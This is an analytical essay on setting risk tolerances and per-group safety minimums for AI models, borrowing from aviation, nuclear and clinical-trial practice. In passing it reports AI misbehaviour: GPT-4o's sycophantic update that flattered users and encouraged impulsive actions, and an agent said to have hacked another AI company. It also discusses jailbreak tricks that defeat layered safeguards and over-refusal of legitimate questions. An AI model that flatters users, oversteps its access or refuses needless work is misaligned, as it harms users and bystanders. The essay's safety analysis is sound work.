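An absolute risk tolerance is the highest probability of a given harm that a developer will accept, whatever risks its competitors accept. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour, according to Ziosi and colleagues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but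 outsiders cannot easily examine it or notice when it becomes laxer.

The main problem with an absolute tolerance is that nobody can check whether a model meets it for the worst harms. The unit also matters, because a tolerance that sounds strict for each model can add up to a much larger risk across the industry. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 per model and ten developers each release five models a year, together they could create a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe every year. In aviation, the regulator avoids this problem by setting the tolerance for the whole industry. A company that sets its own tolerance can pick the unit that makes the number look small.

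A developer can instead count only the risk that its model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other tools. This is sensible where the information is already public, because refusing to explain a standard chemistry textbook protects nobody. Uplift trials also measure risk this way. But the result depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different ones: human performance, earlier states of the world, their own last model and competitors' models. If the baseline includes rival models, every release raises it, so total risk can grow even when each model seems to add a negligible amount.

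This reasoning fails when two companies have equally dangerous models. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophe scenarios. If two models enable the scenario, neither does so uniquely. A baseline fixed at a date before such models existed avoids this problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use one for some of their capability thresholds.

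Requiring each model to be no worse than the last is the easiest rule to apply. The developer can run the same tests on both models, so flaws in the tests that affect both equally cancel out, and it already knows how the old model behaved with real users. European transport regulation has a similar principle, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art.

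Requiring each model to be about as safe as its predecessor allows slow drift, because no test can show that two models are exactly equal and the developer has to allow some difference. If every model may be 10% worse than the last, the newest may be 2.6 times as bad as the original after ten releases, even though each one passed. Comparing every model with the same early one stops the drift, provided that the early one was safe enough. Even then, an equal failure rate does not mean equal risk. If one jailbreak attempt in 100 succeeds on both models, the newer one is still more dangerous if it can run a whole cyberattack and the older one could only write parts of it.

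The remaining option is to weigh expected benefit against expected harm. Only this approach explains why anyone should accept any risk, and it counts what people lose when a company withholds a useful model. Doctors accept harsh side effects from a cancer drug that they would never accept from a headache pill. But a company can always find more benefits, so the minimal level could loosen whenever a model looked especially profitable. Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to measure, which describes most frontier risks.

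British nuclear regulation suggests a way round this. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the final report of a government taskforce, explains that regulators cannot count a plant's climate benefits when they make individual decisions about it. The taskforce wants the government to consider those benefits when it decides how much nuclear risk is tolerable. The benefits would then influence the level once, in public, rather than each time a regulator decides on a plant. The benefits of AI could likewise help to set the level, but not count in the decision on a particular model.

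The best basis for setting the levels probably depends on the harm. For common and limited harms, such as rude or mildly misleading answers, comparison with a fixed earlier model is good enough and takes little work. For severe harms, a developer needs an absolute limit on risk, because comparison with an earlier model cannot show whether the total risk is tolerable.

### How sure a developer should be

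The required confidence depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose that releasing an adequate model brings a gain of B, releasing one below the minimum brings a loss of L, and withholding a model brings neither. If p is the probability that the model is adequate, releasing it is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

p > L / (L + B)

If a wrongful release does four times as much harm as a rightful one does good, the developer needs to be more than 80% sure that a release is rightful, and if it does 99 times as much, more than 99% sure.

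By the same formula, AstraZeneca's 80% implies that L is four times B. The rule is probably more lenient than that, because the 80% comes from an analysis that makes no strong assumption about the drug beforehand. Most drugs fail, so the real probability is usually lower. A ratio of four would seem strict for a company choosing whether to run another trial, since a successful drug can earn far more than the trial costs. *Do strict decision criteria hamper productivity in the pharmaceutical industry?* (2021) simulated drug projects from Phase 2 to the market and found that fairly lenient criteria often gave the highest value, because strict ones discard too many good drugs.

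The value in those simulations is the sponsor's revenue minus its costs. It excludes harm to patients, although the paper cites an estimate that over 800,000 people a year may join Phase 3 trials that fail. An AI developer that adopted the clinical percentages would therefore be relying on a judgement about drug sponsors' finances. AstraZeneca also permits more false "go" decisions (20%) than false stops (10%). The false "go" rate should be the lower of the two where a wrongful release is the worse mistake.

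The table applies the formula to the earlier test, with a minimal level of 2% and a uniform prior.

| Cost of a wrongful release, as a multiple of the gain from a rightful one | Confidence required | Most failures allowed in 500 prompts | Fewest prompts if the model never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 6 | 79 |
| 9 | 90% | 5 | 113 |
| 99 | 99% | 3 | 227 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 1 | 341 |

Raising confidence from 90% to 99.9% only triples the number of prompts needed, while lowering the minimal level from 2% to 0.2% multiplies it by ten, so a developer with an automated test has little excuse for settling for 80% confidence.

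However, these percentages cover only sampling error. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its test misses the dangerous behaviour altogether, more prompts will not make the developer 99% sure, unless it has other good reasons to trust the model.

The formula also assumes that the only alternative to releasing a model is to withhold it for good, but the developer can usually wait and find out more. Suppose that L is four times B, and that a delay would reveal for certain whether the model was adequate but would lose a tenth of the benefit. Releasing at once is then better only if 0.1pB exceeds (1 − p)L, which requires a confidence of about 98% instead of 80%. When a short delay would be informative, a developer should require much more confidence before skipping it.

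The break-even confidence also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. If the company receives all of B but bears only a tenth of L, and the public bears the rest, the company's break-even confidence drops from 80% to about 29%. This is a strong reason for someone outside the company to set the required confidence, or at least to check the estimate of L.

Another simplification is to treat every model below the minimum safety level as equally harmful. A model with a failure rate of 2.1% is hardly worse than one at 1.9%, but one at 20% could be disastrous. A developer who knows roughly how harm grows with the failure rate can weight each possible rate by the harm it would cause. This is more accurate, but harder to explain and easier to manipulate.

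### Harms too rare to measure

A developer can rarely act on the formula's answer for catastrophic harms. If L is a million times B, the required confidence is 99.9999%, which no test of an AI model can support. The formula is also based on a decision's average result. That suits a company that makes many decisions and can recover from the bad ones, but after an irreversible catastrophe there may be no later decisions to make up for it.

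Sampling cannot establish the level either. An aircraft maker would need about 2.3 billion flight-hours without such a failure to show by observation alone, with 90% confidence, that its aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion standard. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and barriers, which they can measure. The draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for this kind of analysis at complex plants, along with several barriers that are as independent as possible.

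An AI developer could try the same calculation. Suppose the model's refusals, a misuse filter and account monitoring each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss only 1 in a million. But if 1 dangerous request in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats all three, the true figure is about 1 in 1,000. The safeguards around a model often rely on similar AI systems, so shared weaknesses are likely. The result therefore depends mostly on how often a single trick defeats all three safeguards, which nobody has measured.

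High confidence can also mislead. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in a million, but allows a 1% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average risk is then about 11 in a million, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the unlikely case. For catastrophic harms, the developer should therefore compare its tolerance with this average rather than ask whether the risk is probably below the limit.

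For large or early releases of radioactivity, ONR wants operators to show either that the accident is physically impossible or, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. The closest AI equivalent to physical impossibility is a model that never learned the dangerous knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering training data can keep such knowledge out of a model for complex scientific subjects, although this is costly and prone to error. A developer with such a model would have a stronger argument than any number of refusals could provide, at least until someone taught the model the missing knowledge.

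### What companies have stated

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The highest score for defining risk tolerance was Meta's 22%, followed by OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%.

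The companies describe the harm better than they describe how likely they would allow it to be. xAI's framework mentions more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's mentions thousands of deaths, but neither attaches a probability. A company could accept a 1 in 10 chance of such a disaster, or 1 in a million, without contradicting either definition. No company described how it chose its tolerance, and almost none reported seeking outside advice or public input. None set a measurable level for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

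The scores measure companies' written frameworks rather than their practice, and they involve a good deal of judgement. Another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% overall, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%. Some frameworks have also changed since they were scored. But the finding on tolerance requires little judgement, because anyone can check whether the documents state a probability.

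It is less clear whether companies could do much better. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company matching its best competitor on every criterion would score 51% overall, but only 28% on the part that covers risk tolerance and thresholds. They suggest that the methods for this part may not exist yet. But the 28% must be too low, because OpenAI already scores that much while trailing Meta on risk tolerance and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, on security thresholds. Companies could therefore improve somewhat by copying each other, though none has specified a probability of severe harm that the others could copy.

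### Two levels in nuclear safety

British nuclear regulators have used a pair of safety levels for decades. In 1987, an inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended that the safety authorities publish how much risk was tolerable, and they did so in 1992. They divided risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The basic safety level is the top of the tolerable region, like the minimal level in a drug profile. The basic safety objective is the bottom of that region, like the profile's target level.

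| Risk | Basic safety level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| One person's death from radiation in an accident | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Normal radiation dose to a member of the public | 1 millisievert a year | 0.02 millisieverts a year |

The two levels differ by a factor of 100 for accidents, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five can still show that a plant lies between them. In the AI example, the levels of 2% and 1% were so close that the same error made them impossible to tell apart. Developers with imprecise tests should probably set their levels at least ten times apart.

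Most nuclear activities fall between the levels. The operator may continue but must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR expects it to adopt every further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an AI developer had the same duty, and a new filter would cost $10 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the filter, but the developer might still have to install it, because a cost of twice the benefit might not count as grossly disproportionate. The clinical rule, by contrast, does not require a drug team in the middle zone to improve its drug.

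ONR may shut down a facility that exceeds the basic safety level, but it can let an existing one continue if the operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk quickly and has a clear plan to do so later. Some old stores of hazardous material, for example, cannot simply be switched off. This reason for an exception does not apply to a company deciding whether to release a new model, because the company can leave the model unreleased.

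To judge what is practicable, ONR looks first at what other facilities have done in similar circumstances. Measuring an AI model against the weakest competitor is the opposite approach. If AI regulators treated the industry's best safeguards as evidence of what is practicable, one careful company would raise the standard for the others, which would have to adopt the same protection or explain why they could not.

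### Whether a target helps

A developer could set only a minimum. The rule would be simpler, and nobody could confuse an aspiration with a requirement. A target may even do harm. A company can win praise for an ambitious target while it releases models that barely meet the minimum, and a committee may agree more readily to a weak minimum if it is paired with a stricter target.

Britain has had the opposite problem. Inspectors were meant to stop asking for improvements once risk fell below the lower nuclear level. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, operators and regulators instead treated that level as a true target, and the duty to reduce risk became a "ratchet" that required ever lower doses for negligible benefit. The review's main example is the 0.02 millisieverts in the table. Regulators calculated it by dividing a broadly acceptable risk of death of one in a million a year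 by the standard estimate that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death. By comparison, people in Britain receive about 2.7 millisieverts a year on average, almost all from natural sources and medicine, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

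The taskforce wanted faster, cheaper nuclear projects, so it had reason to stress the cost of caution. It also calls these targets only one of several causes of high costs. Its criticism has still had an effect. The government is taking forward all of the taskforce's recommendations and aims to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*). Under one recommendation, a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level would be presumed low enough already. In its new draft, ONR has renamed the objective a "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to view it as a target. Consultation on the draft closed in September, and the final version is expected in December 2026 (ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026)).

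AI companies are unlikely to overshoot in the same way. The taskforce found that nuclear operators often lack sharp financial incentives and would rather add complexity than argue with the regulator. A frontier developer loses customers when it delays a model, and in most countries no inspector can hold up the release. Developers would therefore probably ignore a target without consequences.

A rule that sets only a minimum also gives a company no further reason to make a model safer once it passes, so models will tend to cluster just inside the limit. A company that keeps adjusting a model until it passes may also mistake a lucky test result for an improvement and release a model that is really over the limit. Aiming well below the limit protects against this. A safety team can also use a target to decide when to stop. This matters because a model trained to refuse ever more requests will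 start refusing legitimate questions from nurses and security researchers.

A target seems worth having if missing it creates a duty, and the nuclear duty is a good model. A developer whose system falls between the minimum and the target would list the further safeguards available, including those its competitors use, and either adopt each one or publish its reasons for not doing so. Without such a duty, the developer would do better to drop the target and set a stricter minimum. For some harms, the two levels should be the same. The pain-drug profile ruled out opioid side effects in both the minimum and the target, and a developer could likewise decide to tolerate no practical help with a biological weapon, even temporarily.

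## When harms differ across users and bystanders

A model can meet a minimal level for its overall failure rate and still do serious harm to a small group of its users. Suppose the minimal level allows harmful replies in up to 1% of conversations, and the model gives them in 0.5%. Suppose also that 2% of conversations come from people in crisis, and the model gives harmful replies in 10% of those. These conversations add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate, and the failure rate for everyone else is about 0.3%.

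An ordinary test could easily miss this. A sample of 500 conversations in the same proportions as real use contains about 10 from people in crisis, and the model has a 35% chance of handling all 10 without a failure. A single failure among them would not stand out, because a model with an overall failure rate of 0.5% fails two or three times in 500 conversations on average.

The developer therefore has to test each group separately. About 300 conversations without a failure establish with 95% confidence that a group's failure rate is below 1%. A proportional sample would need 15,000 conversations to include 300 from people in crisis, so collecting or writing extra ones for that group takes much less work. A test of this size would almost certainly expose a failure rate of 10%, but even a good model with a rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once and being rejected. With about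 475 conversations, the developer can allow one failure, and the chance of rejecting such a model drops to about 8%.

### How medicine handles subgroups

Regulators often approve a drug that is dangerous for some patients if doctors can keep those patients away from it. Adults can buy aspirin without a prescription, but doctors avoid giving it to children because it can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare disease of the brain and liver. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so pregnancy is a contraindication, a condition that rules out the drug. In the United States, patients who could become pregnant need a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacist may dispense it. A regulator can also limit a drug's label to certain patients, such as adults or people for whom other treatments have failed.

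Finding the right subgroups is harder than protecting them. A team that looks for differences after a trial may find some by chance. If a drug works equally well for everybody and the team tests ten independent subgroups, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40%. ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks, illustrated the problem by dividing the patients by star sign. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths overall, but it appeared slightly harmful for people born under Gemini or Libra.

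Careful teams therefore name a few subgroups in the protocol, give a reason to expect a difference in each, and test whether the effect differs between groups by more than chance would explain. Even then, a trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two halves of the patients as it does to detect an overall effect of the same size.

These precautions stop a company from advertising a benefit that was only luck. An AI developer that copied them would demand strong evidence before accepting that its model harms a group such as teenagers, and small groups would rarely be protected because there is little data on them. A safety rule should instead require the developer to show that the failure rate in each named group is below that group's minimum, so that a lack of data counts against release.

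Medicine also has gatekeepers. Many trials exclude children and pregnant women, and doctors then learn from the label that evidence for these groups is missing. A chatbot has no comparable gatekeeper, so a developer has to assume that the groups it did not test will use the model anyway.

### Joining many levels into one verdict

A developer with results for several groups needs a rule for combining them. Zhao and colleagues define two rules for trials with two endpoints, or measured outcomes. Each endpoint first gets its own rating of "go", "consider" or "no-go".

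- **Either endpoint**: the drug gets "go" if at least one endpoint does, and "no-go" only if both do. This suits a cancer drug that would be worth having if it either shrank tumours or kept more patients free of progression for six months.
- **Both endpoints**: the drug gets "go" only if both endpoints do, and "no-go" if either does. This suits a trial of effectiveness and toxicity, because a drug that works but poisons people is no use.

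All other cases are "consider" under both rules. Zhao and colleagues treat these definitions as adjustable. For example, a team using the either-endpoint rule might prefer "no-go" when one endpoint gets "consider" and the other "no-go".

The choice between the rules matters. The table applies them to two groups of users. Each group has its own test of 500 prompts, with a minimal level of 2% and a target of 1%. The verdicts for each group come from the earlier worked example.

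| True failure rates in the two groups | Both-endpoints rule: go / consider / no-go | Either-endpoint rule: go / consider / no-go |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% | 38% / 37% / 25% | 85% / 13% / 2% |
| 1% and 2% | 4% / 15% / 81% | 64% / 26% / 10% |
| 2% and 2% | 0.4% / 4% / 95% | 13% / 26% / 61% |

Under the either-endpoint rule, a model that is only borderline for one group gets a "go" 64% of the time because it does well with the other. Showing that a model is safe for adults or for teenagers, but not necessarily both, doesn't justify releasing it to everyone. But the same rule is cautious for capability thresholds, because the developer wants any single sign of a dangerous ability to trigger stronger safeguards.

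The both-endpoints rule extends to any number of groups, each of which must pass its own minimum. If a model is unsafe for one group, it can pass only if that group's test gives a false pass, so the chance of a wrongful release is no higher than that test's false-go risk, however many other groups the developer tests.

A developer could instead judge the model by its worst group. If all groups have the same minimum, this is the same requirement but easier to explain. However, the worst measured failure rate tends to be higher than that group's true rate. Suppose ten groups all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the developer tests each with 500 prompts. The worst of the ten will show 8 or more failures 76% of the time, which is enough for a "no-go". One remedy is to plan a single retest with fresh prompts for any group that gets a "no-go". A group at the target level then gets two "no-go"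 results in a row less than 2% of the time. But the retest also gives a group at the minimal level a second chance to pass, which raises its chance of a wrongful "go" from 6.5% to about 12%.

### Letting gains offset losses

A weighted sum is more forgiving. Saint-Hilary, Robert and Gasparini, in *Decision-making in drug development using a composite definition of success*, use one to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. They rescale the result on each criterion so that the worst value scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then calculate

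score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where each u is a rescaled result and each w is a weight chosen by the decision-makers, with the weights adding up to 1. The balance is favourable if the drug scores higher than the control treatment. In their invented example of an antidepressant, the higher dose works better but causes more side effects, and the weights determine how much extra effect makes up for them.

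An overall failure rate weights each group by its share of the conversations. Suppose a new version of the model from the start of this section fails people in crisis 12% of the time instead of 10%, but fails everyone else 0.2% of the time instead of 0.3%. Its overall rate drops from 0.5% to about 0.44%, so it looks like an improvement. But the new version is worse if a harmful reply to someone in crisis counts as more than about 2.5 times as bad as a harmful reply to anyone else. The developer's verdict thus depends on a weight that it may never have consciously chosen.

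Saint-Hilary and colleagues define success by more than the sum. The drug must also show a statistically significant and clinically meaningful effect, and it must meet all the conditions in every one of the large final trials. They recommend reporting the probability of meeting each condition alongside the sum, so the team can see which condition is hardest to meet. Their method leaves out rare and long-term side effects because the data are usually missing when the team has to decide.

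An AI developer could use a similar combination. A model would have to meet the minimum for every group, whatever the gains elsewhere, and the developer could then use a weighted sum to compare the models that do. A small loss for one group would be acceptable in return for a large gain for another, but only if both groups stayed at or above their minimums.

### What strictness costs

Requiring a product to pass on every attribute leads to many wrongful rejections. Suppose a product has ten independent attributes, is exactly at the target on all of them, and has a 10% false-stop risk on each. The chance that it passes all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the developer wrongly stops it 65% of the time. With twenty attributes, such as four harms in each of five groups, the developer wrongly stops it 88% of the time.

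The risks are usually lower than this because attributes are seldom independent. A model that refuses dangerous requests from adults tends to refuse them from teenagers too. If the results always moved together, the chance of a wrongful stop would be 10% regardless of the number of attributes. The results are even more strongly correlated when a developer scores the same conversations for several harms. Zhao and colleagues account for this dependence in drug trials by counting how many patients have both a response and a toxic reaction, only one of them, or neither.

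With ten independent attributes, the developer has to cut the false-stop risk on each to about 1% to bring the overall risk back to 10%. If the false-go risk stays at 10%, this takes roughly twice as many prompts per attribute, which is a modest increase for automated tests.

Setting the minimal and target levels further apart helps even more. Suppose each of ten groups has a minimal level of 1% and a target of 0.1%, and the developer requires 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the minimum. With 1,000 conversations per group, the model passes in a group if it has at most 4 failures. A model at the target in all ten groups then fails in at least one of them only about 4% of the time. The strictness of separate minima is therefore a weak argument against them where tests are cheap, but a strong one where each result needs a clinician or an expert attacker. It is also a good reason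 to list only a few, carefully chosen groups.

### People in distress

Some real groups account for far less than 2% of conversations. The table shows estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the effect of an update to GPT-5. Each test score is the share of replies that followed OpenAI's guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult conversations on that topic.

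| Signs in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | Test score before and after | Fall in poor replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes less direct signs. Gizmodo calculated from these percentages that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania.

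A random sample of 500 messages would have a 78% chance of containing none with signs of suicide risk. OpenAI would need to sample about 600,000 messages to collect 300 that have such signs. Even if the model failed on a tenth of the messages with these signs, those failures would add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so no minimal level set for the average could protect this group.

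OpenAI's figures show a large improvement, but an outsider cannot use them to check whether the model meets a minimal level for this group, because that requires knowing the rate of poor replies that remains. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The test scores don't give that rate either, because OpenAI chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail and says that the results do not represent ordinary use.

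There is also some doubt about what counts as a failure. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a model could have a failure rate well under 1% by one clinician's standards and well over it by another's. A developer could reduce the problem by reserving its strictest minimum for failures that few clinicians would dispute, such as giving instructions for suicide, and setting a looser minimum for clumsy or cold replies.

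Danger can also build up across conversations that look harmless one at a time. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. In tests spanning several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe replies by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. A test that scores each conversation separately cannot detect this danger. For people in crisis, the developer should probably set the minimum safety level per user over weeks instead of per conversation.

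### Teenagers

OpenAI already applies different standards to different users. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT automatically gives a more protective version to people who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for these users on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. It also reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas tested separately for under-18s. These results only compare Astra with the previous model, so they cannot show that either was safe enough.

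The Youth AI Safety Institute, an outside group within the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, has tested the teenage version against a fixed minimum. The institute designates some severe harms as "Red Lines". According to its methodology, the current minimum for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis is 95%. The institute sets thresholds for each test plan, based on clinical guidance and expert advice, and may update them.

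The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again when OpenAI launched a new version on 18 August. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the new version refused explicit sexual roleplay but fell below the 95% threshold on three of the five Red Lines. The new version failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk".

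A product tested against five separate thresholds has five chances to fail by bad luck. If ChatGPT's true pass rate were 97% on every Red Line, and the institute had used 100 independent prompts for each, ChatGPT would have fallen below 95% on at least one Red Line about a third of the time, but on three or more only about 0.5% of the time. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain three or more failures, unless the tests were much smaller than this or their prompts closely resembled one another.

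The prompts may still have been unrepresentative. OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its teenage safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). When the institute's testers discussed suicide from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no alerts were sent to parents, though accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did trigger some. A system that judges users partly by past behaviour may well treat a tester's new account differently from a real teenager's. But some real teenagers also have new accounts, and their parents would expect the alerts to work.

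### The GPT-4o update

Users' reactions, like an average failure rate, can mislead. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including over mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

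OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call". It completed the release on 25 April, began to withdraw the update three days later, and needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version.

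Training was partly the cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that each seemed beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often like agreement, so users harmed by a sycophantic model may be among those who rate it highly. Averaging user ratings can therefore count a harm as a benefit.

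Requiring every group to pass its minimum would not have stopped the release, because nobody had set a minimum for sycophancy. The only warning came from people who had spent time with the model. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. Previously, good results elsewhere could outweigh a serious concern. The new rule is a sensible addition to any set of numerical levels, since no list of groups and harms will be complete.

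### Bystanders

A developer can choose different settings for users who are teenagers or in crisis, but not for people who don't use the model. For example, a hospital whose computers go down after an AI-assisted cyberattack may have no account with the developer. Medicine has a few similar problems. A sedative's label can warn patients not to drive, but other people on the road depend on patients to obey it. In a cyberattack, the user is often trying to cause the harm, so a warning is useless.

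US states have sued OpenAI over alleged harms to both users and bystanders. Daily Sabah's *Florida sues OpenAI in first state-level case against ChatGPT* reports that Florida sued in June 2026, accusing the company of allowing ChatGPT to assist mass shooters and encourage users to commit suicide. In October, at least eight states filed or joined similar cases under their consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of creating AI agents that hacked into other companies.

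The courts have not established these claims, and the allegations may all date from before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and keeps improving them. It also said that a review of misaligned models had found nothing comparable to the July incident, in which an agent hacked another AI company. The different parts of the lawsuits still call for different remedies. Better settings for teenagers might address the complaints about children, but they would not help a company that an agent hacked.

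A failure rate per user or per conversation is a poor measure of harm to bystanders. Suppose a billion people use a model, 1 in 100,000 of them tries to carry out a serious cyberattack with its help, and the safeguards stop 99% of these attempts. That leaves 100 successful attackers, only 1 in 10 million users, but if each attack hits 50 organisations, there are 5,000 victims. The minimal level for bystanders should therefore limit the total expected harm from all use of the model. If the number of users doubles and the share of attackers stays the same, the share of attempts that succeed has to fall from 1% to 0.5% to stay within the limit.

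Bystanders also have a stronger claim than users that benefits should not outweigh the harm to them. A chatbot may endanger a user during a depressive episode but may also help them, and a weighted sum can count both effects. The hacked hospital bears a loss so that other people can benefit, and it never agreed to this. Better answers for users should therefore not excuse a model that exceeds the limit for bystanders.

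The developer can protect bystanders only by restricting the people or agents that might harm them. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses when they come from users flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Programmes that give trusted users more access also rely on sorting users by risk. Both measures are weaker than a setting for a vulnerable user, because an attacker has an incentive to look harmless or open a new account. A developer should therefore assume that capable attackers will sometimes get the ordinary settings, and test those settings against the limit for bystanders.

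### A minimum for each group

These considerations suggest a two-level profile with separate rows for the groups most at risk. The numbers below are illustrative. The last column gives the test size needed to establish the minimal level with 95% confidence if the model never fails.

| Group | Minimal level | Target level | Fewest conversations without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1% harmful replies | 0.1% | About 300 |
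| Under-18s | 0.5% harmful replies | 0.05% | About 600 |
| People in crisis | 0.1% clearly dangerous replies | 0.01% | About 3,000 |
| Bystanders | A limit on total expected harm | A tenth of that limit | Other evidence needed |

The developer would choose the groups before testing, based on evidence that they face a higher risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards call for identifying likely users, intended uses and foreseeable misuses during planning, but that most AI organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The developer would then test each group with enough conversations to judge it separately, and release the model only if every group met its minimum. The developer could use a weighted sum to help choose between models that passed.

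If the model failed the test for a group of users, the response would depend on whether the developer could reliably recognise members of that group. If so, the developer might release the model with different settings for them, much as a regulator adds a contraindication, provided that the model passed a new test for the group with those settings. If not, the ordinary settings would have to be safe enough for the group. If the model failed the test for bystanders, the developer would withhold it, or at least the function that made it dangerous.

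The group's minimum has to cover all its members, including those whom the system fails to recognise. Suppose that the teenage settings produce harmful replies to 0.5% of teenagers' requests and the adult settings produce them in 5%. If the system recognises 80% of teenagers and they all send similar numbers of requests, the failure rate for teenagers as a whole is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

The settings look excellent when tested alone, but the system is far from meeting a minimum of 1% for teenagers as a group, let alone the 0.5% in the table. To get below 1%, it would have to recognise at least 89% of them. Such recognition failed in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, where accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

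### Objections to separate minima

The proposal would give developers a reason to find out more about their users. ChatGPT estimates age from signals such as when people are active, how they use the service and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the more protective version. Adults placed in that version by mistake can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version and that they objected to handing over more personal details to get out of it.

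Notebookcheck reports that the age check uses a live selfie, a government identity document or both. Persona says it deletes the document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the date of birth. These limits make the check less intrusive, though users have to trust both companies to keep to them. The intrusion may be worth it for age, because one check settles the question and the danger to children is serious.

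Mental distress is a much harder case because it changes from week to week, no document can prove or disprove it, and a leaked record of it could do real damage. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries received an average score of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. People who know that a chatbot keeps such notes may also hide their distress from it, which would prevent it from helping or protecting them.

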